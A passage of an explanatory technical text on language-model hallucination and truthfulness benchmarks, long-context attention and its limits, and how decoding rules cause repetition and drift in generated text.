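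A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. GPT-3's best result was 58%, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. Only 21% of all its answers with that prompt were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. With the ordinary prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 gave fewer true answers than smaller ones. The table shows percentages of all answers.

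| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

The last column complicates the main finding that larger models are less truthful. Answers that were true but uninformative fell from 22.8% to 2.2%, which more than accounts for the drop in true answers. Larger models gave answers with more information, but most of the added information was false. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

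Evasive answers are only part of the explanation. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, comparing the probabilities a model gave to prepared true and false answers. Larger models did worse there too, and none did significantly better than chance. The researchers then turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these questions. This is good evidence that misconceptions, rather than odd phrasing in the questions, caused the larger models' worse performance.

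More than half the questions in TruthfulQA were included because the largest GPT-3 model had answered them incorrectly, which made that model look worse than it was. On the other 380 questions, its average truth score was 0.284, slightly above the 0.258 of the 6.7-billion-parameter version. The smallest model still scored highest, at 0.378.

DeepMind's models showed the opposite trend. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, reports that multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA rose with model size within the Gopher family, reaching 29.5% with no examples in the prompt. Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise, because DeepMind assembled the training text about a year before the test appeared. Hoffmann and colleagues later reported a score of 43.6% for Chinchilla. These multiple-choice scores can't be compared with GPT-3's 58%, which was for written answers.

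Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, so its higher score is consistent with the idea that smaller models are more truthful. But the score is evidence against the proposed reason, because Chinchilla predicts human text better than Gopher and should have repeated more misconceptions if models simply imitated that text. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that better modelling of the training text can by itself substantially improve results on this test. One possible explanation is that the text contains both popular myths and corrections of them, and a stronger model is better at recognising which of the two fits a question.

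The effect of examples supports that reading. With ten solved questions in the prompt, Gopher's score rose from 29.5% to 43.7% and Chinchilla's from 43.6% to 66.7%. As with GPT-3 on Natural Questions, the examples probably helped mostly by showing what kind of answer to give, and in this case that the popular answer is often wrong. Lin and colleagues intended the test for use without examples and suspected that adding them would overstate how truthful a model is in practice.

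A TruthfulQA score therefore depends on both what a model has stored and the kind of answer it treats as expected. The benchmark tests misconceptions that many people share, so the score is a poor measure of how often a model will invent a birthday or a book title. A model could also score 100% by declining every question.

### What the model's probabilities reveal

A model can word an answer confidently even when it assigns that answer a low probability. GPT-2 got nearly all of Natural Questions wrong, but Radford and colleagues report that it was right on 63.1% of the 1% of questions where it assigned its answers the highest probability. Its probabilities therefore helped show which answers were likely to be right, although it worded them all with the same confidence.

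Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 20% chance of being right, about 20% of them are. Such a model can still hallucinate constantly. If its best guess at a birthday has a probability of 2% and it writes that guess down, it will be wrong 98% of the time. The low probability could be used to decide when to abstain, but ordinary decoding doesn't use it that way.

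*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested how far a model could use that information, using base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size and with examples in the prompt. This held even for TruthfulQA, where larger models no longer did worse once they could see all the options before choosing.

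The good results depended on the options including a right answer. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Putting twenty examples in the prompt did not correct this bias. A model with such a bias is poorly suited to telling a user that it has no answer.

In another experiment, the model first answered a question and then estimated the probability that its answer was true. Without examples, these estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. They became more useful with 20 examples, and improved further on short-answer questions when the model was also shown several of its other attempts. Answers it rated as more than 50% likely to be true were right much more often than its answers in general. Models were worse at judging their own answers than those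 of smaller models, possibly because a model's mistakes are statements it rates as plausible.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. For each TriviaQA question, they drew 30 answers and counted the right ones. If 20 were right, the training data got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They measured success by how often a question the model could answer received a higher score than one it could not, with 0.5 as the level of chance. After training on trivia alone, the largest model reached

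- 0.864 on new trivia questions,
- 0.928 on arithmetic,
- 0.687 on writing short programs,
- 0.606 on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word.

On LAMBADA, the model gave low scores to nearly every item, and training on all four tasks raised the result to 0.853. The skill therefore transferred only partly to kinds of questions the model had not been trained on.

The predictor may also have learned which questions are hard for any model, rather than which ones its own model gets wrong. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's. All these results concern base models, and training on human feedback can distort the probabilities these results rely on.

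### Galactica

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, with a public web demo. It closed the demo three days later.

Galactica's developers chose its training text with unusual care. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on 106 billion tokens. Of these tokens, 83% came from 48 million scientific papers, and most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases. The team called the collection "highly curated" and contrasted it with the unfiltered web text used to train other models. Galactica scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. Special markers around each citation in the training text let users request a suitable reference for any passage.

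According to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*, academics found that Galactica credited real scientists with papers nobody had written. MIT Technology Review, as quoted in the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), reported that it wrote encyclopedia articles about the history of bears in space as readily as articles about protein complexes. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, academics describe asking it about their own fields. It used the right technical terms but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms.

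These failures fit the statistical account, in which accurate training text doesn't prevent hallucination. Citations have a rigid format, and many papers are rarely cited. After a marker that opens a reference, the model can easily produce an author, a title and a year that suit the topic without having stored a matching paper. The space bears case is different because the prompt presupposed a subject that doesn't exist, and encyclopedia articles rarely begin by denying that their subject exists.

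Taylor and colleagues had warned in their paper that a model storing information in its parameters may blend facts together. A year later, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023) that the company had closed the demonstration so that people would not be misled into using it. She said Meta had meant it as a research project, but the public expected a product and the company had published no guide to responsible use. She also maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. The published examples cannot show whether she was right, because users naturally shared the worst ones. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after the demonstration closed and had the same weakness, which OpenAI described in its announcement.

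### Accuracy and hallucination rate in newer tests

Newer tests count wrong answers separately from missing ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote their test for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them against leading models to keep them hard. The models have no search tool, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of each,

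accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. An overall index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

The table converts some published scores into answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5's scores are from April 2026 and come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. The other scores are from 2025.

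| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5, meaning it was more likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one, but it gave fewer wrong answers overall because it knew more. How often users see false statements depends on how much a model knows and how hard the questions are, as well as on its hallucination rate. The test questions are much harder than everyday ones, so everyday use should produce fewer errors.

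The hallucination rate of some models fell sharply during 2026. In March, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported a record low of 22% for a model well behind the leaders in general ability. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% for a Google model on version 1.1 of the test, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That means at most about two wrong answers per 100 questions if the 2025 definition still applies, or about four if the 4.2% refers to all questions.

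The revised test may not match the old one exactly, but a gap between 86% and 4.2% among leading models of the same year is too large to come from differences in stored knowledge. It suggests that how readily a model abstains depends heavily on how developers train it, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AA-Omniscience among the tests in the company's main index, so at least one prominent ranking penalises errors as Kalai and colleagues recommended.

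*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a broader suite from Google, averages accuracy over four tests: answering from memory, answering with a search tool, keeping to a supplied document, and answering questions about images. The memory test has 2,104 questions, all with answers in Wikipedia, chosen partly because they were difficult for a group of open models. In the published scores, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4% on the memory test, 83.8% with search and 68.8% overall. Claude 4.5 Opus scored only 30.6% from memory but 73.2% with search. Because the headline score is plain accuracy, declining to answer when unsure scores no better than guessing wrongly.

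Fixed questions also miss whatever a model writes when it chooses its own material. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had models write encyclopedias from memory. Starting from an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, each on a subject linked from an earlier one. The researchers broke a sample of the articles into single claims and compared them with Wikipedia and selected websites. They searched by subject name alone, so that an article's own claims could not steer the search for evidence. In a random sample, the evidence

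- supported 68.4% of the claims,
- contradicted 1.2%,
- left 30.5% undecided.

Saeed and Razniewski say in places that the model's main failing is "silence, not error", meaning that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts many of its claims. That is too generous, because no source will contradict details the model invents about an obscure subject. They concede elsewhere that the undecided claims could be either rare knowledge or plausible invention. The true share of correct claims could therefore be between about 68% and 99%, even before allowing for mistakes by the model that judged them. Support for the claims fell from 94.0% for subjects one link from the start to 56.0% at six links, while Wikipedia's coverage of the subjects fell from 100% to 51%.

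A model's accuracy depends heavily on whether it can choose which facts to state. GPT-5-mini scored only 16.0% on the FACTS memory test, although at least two-thirds of the claims in its encyclopedia articles were true. In an article, a model can include what it recalls easily and leave out the rest, but to answer a question it has to recall one particular fact.

Long answers to expert questions remain much less reliable. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a 2026 test with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the model's rate of invented references from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from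 83.9% to 29.5%, so a reader who checks only that a source exists will miss most of the remaining errors.

Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Wider use of AI by lawyers probably explains much of the increase.

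## How a model uses text from many pages back

Long-range coherence depends on how well a model uses the text in its context window, such as a name that a story introduced three pages earlier. Factual recall draws instead on what the model has stored in its parameters. In a Transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so the model needs it to use that name later in the story.

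### Self-attention

In self-attention, the positions of a single text attend to one another. The model computes three new vectors from the vector at each position. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful there, the key encodes what kind the position contains, and the value is the information it can pass on. Feed-forward layers also have keys and values, but those are fixed parameters, whereas attention computes them afresh for every text. Vaswani and colleagues write the step as

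Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

- Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each position.
- QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of positions, the inner product of one position's query and the other's key.
- d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would make training harder.
- The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for each position add up to 1.

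Suppose a story begins with Elena and Tom boarding a ship, and 600 tokens later a sentence starts with "Then she". In this invented example, each vector has four numbers. The first stands for "person" and the second for "female". The query at "she" is (2, 2, 0, 0).

| Earlier token | Key | Score | Score / √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 84% |
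| Tom | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 11% |
| ship | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |

The output at "she" is therefore 84% Elena's value, and the model can use it to predict what comes next. In a real model, the individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

A recurrent network would instead have to carry Elena's name through 600 updates of its internal state. If each update kept 99% of the information, only 0.24% would remain. The most common recurrent design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates that help it preserve chosen information, but it still has to retain the name through every update.

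Attention also has difficulty with long texts, because all the earlier tokens share the weight. If the story contained another 1,500 tokens with a score of 0, each would have an exponential of 1, and Elena's weight would fall from 84% to 3.5%. To prevent this, the model must learn to give irrelevant tokens much lower scores. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over positions blurs detail, and they use eight attention heads per layer partly to counteract this blurring. Even with a direct link to a distant name, the model may still fail to use it.

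### The cost of a longer window

Full attention computes a score for every pair of positions. A text of 512 tokens has 512², or 262,144, pairs, and one of 2,048 tokens has 4,194,304, 16 times as many. The mask that blocks attention to later tokens removes nearly half the pairs at both lengths, so the ratio stays about the same. A text of a million tokens has about 240,000 times as many pairs as one of 2,048.

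The amount of computation was still manageable for the first GPT models. "Attention Is All You Need" estimates that an attention layer needs about n² × d operations for n tokens and vectors of length d, while a recurrent layer needs n × d². Attention therefore needs fewer operations when n is smaller than d. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens and vectors of length 1,600, so its attention layers needed fewer operations than recurrent layers would have.

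OpenAI doubled the context window with each new model, from 512 tokens in GPT to 1,024 in GPT-2 and 2,048 in GPT-3. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the window grew from less than 400 words to about 1,500, or around three pages. When a text is longer than the window, the model usually loses the oldest tokens. A character from the first page can then influence the story only if later text, or an outline in the prompt, mentions them again.

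### Designs that reached further

The earliest of these designs came out before GPT. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) trained models to write Wikipedia articles from the article's title and source material, which came from the article's citations and from web searches. The sources were often far too long for any model, so a simple program ranked their paragraphs by how well the words matched the title, and the model received the highest-ranked ones.

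"Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences" (2018) alternated two kinds of attention that needed less memory, because its ordinary Transformer ran out of memory beyond 4,000 tokens. Local layers divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens and let tokens attend only within their own block. Memory-compressed layers covered the whole text but merged each group of three neighbouring keys into one, and did the same with the values. With five such layers, the model could take in 11,000 tokens.

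People rated the Wikipedia opening sections the model wrote on a scale from 1 to 5. The model scored 4.2 for structure and coherence, compared with 2.3 for a recurrent network and 2.7 for the selected source text alone. But the recurrent network had received only 500 tokens of source text, and half of all Wikipedia openings are shorter than 80 words, so the ratings are weak evidence of coherence over several pages.

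As a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues also trained models to write whole articles. One wrote up to about 2,200 tokens from 6,000 tokens of sources, and another wrote up to 4,000 tokens from the title alone. They report plausible sections and coherence across several paragraphs, but the published samples are less impressive. Given only the title "Wings Over Kansas", which belongs to an aviation website, the second model described an album in one sample, a 1965 event co-hosted by Mel Brooks in another and a 2010 film in a third. The album sample has the form of a music article but contradicts its own invented facts. "Jump" is first the lead single and later the second single, and a different song then becomes the lead single.

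To use text from further back, the model in *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) processes a text in segments and stores the vectors it computed for the previous segment. Tokens in the new segment can attend to these stored vectors as well as to one another. The stored vectors already contain information from the segment before that one, so each additional layer extends the model's reach. According to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), the maximum extension is the number of layers times the number of stored positions, so 12 layers with 512 stored positions would add up to 6,144 tokens. Training doesn't adjust the stored vectors, which limits the computation it requires.

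The *Transformer-XL* paper reports that the model learned dependencies 80% longer than recurrent networks did and 450% longer than ordinary Transformers. After training on Wikipedia articles alone, it could write what Dai and colleagues call reasonably coherent articles thousands of tokens long. However, information from the most distant text it can use has to pass through many layers, so the link is much less direct than in ordinary attention.

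Sparse attention leaves out most pairs of tokens. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) split each attention step between two patterns. In one, a position attends to the most recent l positions, and in the other, to every l-th position before it, where l is close to √n and n is the sequence length. Information from any earlier token can then reach the current one in two steps, through an intermediate position. For 16,384 tokens, l is 128, so each position attends to at most 256 others. The total is about 4.2 million pairs, the same number as full attention needs for 2,048 tokens. In general, the number of pairs grows with n√n instead of n².

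Regular spacing works well for images, but in text the useful word could be anywhere. Child and colleagues therefore divided text into blocks and had the last few positions of each block pass information to all later blocks. Brown and colleagues used a similar approach in GPT-3, alternating layers of full attention with layers of sparse, mostly local attention. GPT-3's window was still only 2,048 tokens, although Child and colleagues had shown that sequences of a million were possible in principle.

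### The LAMBADA scores

Scores on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, rose rapidly over the same years. When the test appeared in 2016, Paperno and colleagues found that no language model could beat picking a random capitalised word from the passage, a method that was right 7% of the time.

| System | Year | How researchers ran the test | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier language model | 2018 | ordinary prediction | 19 |
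| GPT-2 | 2019 | ordinary prediction | 52.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | with a word filter | 63.2 |
| Turing-NLG (17 billion parameters) | 2020 | not stated | 68.0 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | no examples | 76.2 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | one example with a blank | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | several examples with blanks | 86.4 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | no examples | 77.4 |
| PaLM | 2022 | no examples | 77.9 |

The figures for GPT-2 and the 19% before it come from Radford and colleagues, Chinchilla's from Hoffmann and colleagues, and PaLM's from *PaLM* (2023). The jump from 19% overstates the improvement, because a specialised system that could choose only words from the passage had already set a record of 59.2%, four points below GPT-2's best result. But GPT-2 had no training for the task and could choose any word, including the 19% of answers that do not appear in the passage.

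The longer windows can't explain this progress. LAMBADA passages average about 75 tokens, so even GPT's 512-token window could hold six of them. Model size mattered much more. The GPT-2 models all had the same window, but their scores rose from 46.0% with 117 million parameters to 63.2% with 1.5 billion.

How researchers presented the test also had a large effect. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) includes a passage in which the narrator receives a small statuette of a guardian angel and takes it as "some sort of sign". The final sentence stops at "I don't care about", and the missing last word is "signs". An ordinary language model could reasonably continue with "the" or "his" instead of ending the sentence there.

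Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's errors were of this kind. Filtering out common words that rarely end a sentence raised its score by more than 10 points. Brown and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank version also added 10 points to GPT-3's score when the prompt contained several solved examples. A single example made every model worse, probably because one was too few to make the pattern clear, and the smallest model lost almost 20 points even with several. The zero-shot scores of GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM all lie between 76% and 78%, probably more because of the format than because of any limit on how well these models use context.

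The format affects other models' scores too. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that a version of T5 scored only 6.2% on the original test, compared with 72.5% for a GPT-3 model of similar size. T0, a model made by fine-tuning that T5 on many tasks, scored 27.8% when the passages had blanks. Its score rose to 40.5% when the researchers also switched to GPT-3's copy of the test, which keeps capital letters and normal spacing.

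The T0 researchers suspect that GPT-3 also benefited from having seen the passages in training. They cite Brown and colleagues' estimate that 57% of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data. But Brown and colleagues' own analysis suggests this overlap had a negligible effect on the score.

### Whether models used the distant text

LAMBADA covers a paragraph at most. To find out whether models use text from further back, researchers damaged the earlier part of a text and measured how much worse the predictions became.

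Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how much earlier text an LSTM uses when trained on news and Wikipedia articles. In principle the network could use everything it had read, but its perplexity was within 1% of its best value with only the last 150 tokens of a news article or the last 250 of a Wikipedia article. Shuffling words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on its predictions, but replacing them with unrelated text made the predictions worse. The network therefore still used these distant words as a rough guide to the topic, but made almost no use of their order.

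Beyond the current sentence, only nouns, verbs and other content words had much influence on the network's predictions. The network needed only the last 10 tokens to predict an article such as "the", but it benefited from more than 200 when predicting rare words.

Sun, Krishna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), using Transformers that accept 8,192 tokens. Their main model was the 490-million-parameter Routing Transformer, which saves computation by comparing queries and keys only within groups of similar ones. It had one of the best published scores for predicting the text of PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919.

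The Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context. Sun and colleagues then took an 8,000-token context and shuffled up to 6,000 of the more distant tokens, or replaced them with a passage from another book. Neither change had much effect on overall perplexity, though shuffling improved it very slightly.

There were a few exceptions:

- The model predicted a word better if it had appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier and nowhere since, such as the name of a character who returns.
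- It could continue chapter numbers. Changing the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens back, made the model thousands of times less likely to predict "V" for the next chapter.
- Novels and other continuous books benefited from up to about 5,000 tokens of context, while magazines and collections benefited less.

Perplexity averages over many words that are easy to predict from nearby text, so even a model that made perfect use of the previous chapter might have only slightly lower perplexity. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the model a passage and six possible continuations of 128 tokens each, all from the same book, and tested whether it assigned the lowest perplexity to the real one. Accuracy was poor and did not improve when the context grew beyond 2,000 tokens. In another test, they inserted an exact copy of the upcoming text earlier in the passage. The copy greatly helped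 the model predict the text when it was within 512 tokens, but did not help at all when it was more than 2,000 tokens back.

These results are good evidence that a larger window alone did not make a model follow a long story. They may not apply fully to GPT-3, which has over 350 times as many parameters as the Routing Transformer and uses full attention in half its layers. GPT-3's window is only 2,048 tokens, and Sun and colleagues still found clear benefits from context up to about that distance. Its main limitation on long texts was probably that the earlier pages did not fit in this window.

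### Million-token windows

Windows grew much faster after 2022. According to the timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 2 could take 100,000 tokens in July 2023, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a million in February 2024, and xAI's Grok 4.20 two million in February 2026. A new way of encoding positions helped. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that it makes a model's window easier to extend.

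*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that the models of that time used these longer windows unevenly. The models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the prompt, and often missed it when it was in the middle. Newer tests mostly measure how performance changes as the text gets longer.

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models at eight input lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included finding planted items, combining scattered facts, following links in a network, answering questions about documents and understanding code. The table shows average scores out of 100 over two ranges of length.

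| Model | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0 |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5 |

The average drop over the 26 models was 24.3%. This understates the effect of length, because a third of the overall score comes from tests that stay the same in both columns. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the smallest drop, the scores that vary with length fell by 12% to 13%.

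Scores for finding information fell most as texts got longer. In one test, the model has to pick out the right one of eight similar items planted in a long text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens but 49.7% over the whole range of lengths, which implies about 45% beyond 128,000. Its ability to learn a classification task from examples in the prompt hardly changed, and its scores for understanding code fell relatively little.

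Some of the drops occurred because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of texts that were too long for a model's window, so the model never received part of the evidence. This probably doesn't explain Gemini's result, because Google has offered million-token windows since 2024. Huang and colleagues also left out long summaries because they found no reliable way to score them, so *ATLAS* tests how well models read long texts but not whether they can write consistent ones.

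Other tests show similar declines. In *CorpusQA* (2026), which asks questions about whole collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 11 models and found that scores fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. They fell fastest on questions that required combining facts from several documents. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 scored lower than a 3-billion-parameter model did at 32,000, and it invented answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions about things that did not exist, even with the documents in its window.

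Current models use far more text than those of 2022. Several score well at 128,000 tokens, about 60 times GPT-3's window, though their scores depend on the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Many did well on the basic versions, but all of their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. The researchers usually limited each answer to 16,000 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short, but length is clearly only one of the things that make a text hard to use.

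## How choosing one word at a time causes repetition and drift

Attention can let a model use a name from much earlier in the text, but a decoding rule still chooses each token. The model predicts the next token from text that includes those choices, and ordinary decoding never revises them. In 2019, generated text often repeated itself or drifted off its subject, and the decoding rule largely determined which.

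### Decoding rules

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step:

xₜ = argmax p(x | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable next token has a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although starting with B would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. At each step it extends all of them with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the b most probable results, where b is the beam width. With b = 2, it would find the more probable text that starts with B.

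Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes how evenly they are spread. If uᵢ is the model's raw score for token i,

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σ exp(uⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens. Two further rules drop the improbable tokens and rescale the rest. For a set V of tokens to keep,

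p′(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j), where the sum runs over the tokens in V

In top-k sampling, V is the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, in which V is the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. The table applies each rule to the same five tokens.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
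|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.123 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.8 | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |

For the nucleus row, the first two tokens add up to only 0.7. The third brings the total to 0.85, so the rule keeps three tokens and divides each probability by 0.85. The number of tokens it keeps varies from step to step, whereas top-k sampling always keeps the same number. After "the United States of", one token may be enough, while "she picked up the" could have hundreds of sensible continuations.

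### Why the most probable text repeats

Holtzman and colleagues had a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured how predictable each text was to GPT-2.

| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28 |
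| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search, b = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Sampling, all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 |

A perplexity of 1.50 means that GPT-2 gave the tokens in its greedy text a typical probability of about 67%, compared with 8% for the tokens people wrote. People often use words that are hard to predict, because text made up only of obvious words would tell the reader almost nothing. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this unpredictability is a basic property of language. A decoding method that searches harder for the most probable text therefore produces text less like human writing.

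The loops come from a feedback effect in which each appearance of a phrase makes GPT-2 more likely to repeat it. This held for most phrases the researchers tried, including random ones. Given a sentence about stranded whales to continue, GPT-2 with beam search repeatedly produced the claim that their number had risen by more than 50 per cent.

Sampling from all the tokens avoids loops but causes drift. Tens of thousands of tokens are each improbable, but together they have a substantial share of the probability. If unsuitable tokens had a combined probability of only 1% at each step, a 200-token passage would have an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model would then have to continue from it. In the whale example, full sampling soon produced a "white-bat and umidauda migration".

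Nucleus sampling largely avoided both problems and had the best combined score for quality and diversity, 0.97 out of 1. But top-k sampling with k = 640 scored 0.94 and looped slightly less. The experiment strongly supports cutting off improbable tokens, but it is much weaker evidence that the nucleus rule is the best way to do so. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why a cut-off works. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, they proved that a suitable probability threshold can exclude every token that could never occur in real text.

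### Training against repetition

Changing the decoding rule leaves the model's probabilities as they were. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the training instead. Ordinary training only rewards a model for giving the right token a high probability. Their method adds a penalty for giving a high probability to tokens that would be repeats:

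loss = −log p(xₜ) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

Here xₜ is the correct token, c runs over all the other tokens that have already appeared in the passage, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is 1, a repeated token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11.

In a second stage of training, the model writes 100-token continuations, and the penalty applies to tokens in any phrase it has repeated. This stage took only 1,500 steps. The researchers tested both stages on a 16-layer Transformer trained on Wikipedia and measured what share of the four-word sequences in each continuation were repeats.

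| Training | Greedy decoding (%) | Beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2 | 52.3 |
| Penalty on single tokens | 28.3 | 33.6 |
| Both stages | 5.8 | 1.3 |

Human text had a repetition score of 0.6%. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with the second stage alone cut its repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%. Paid judges preferred the new model's text to the ordinary model's 82% of the time when both used beam search. The new model's 59% win rate against nucleus sampling was not statistically significant, but a smaller group of language researchers preferred the new model's text in that comparison 83% of the time.

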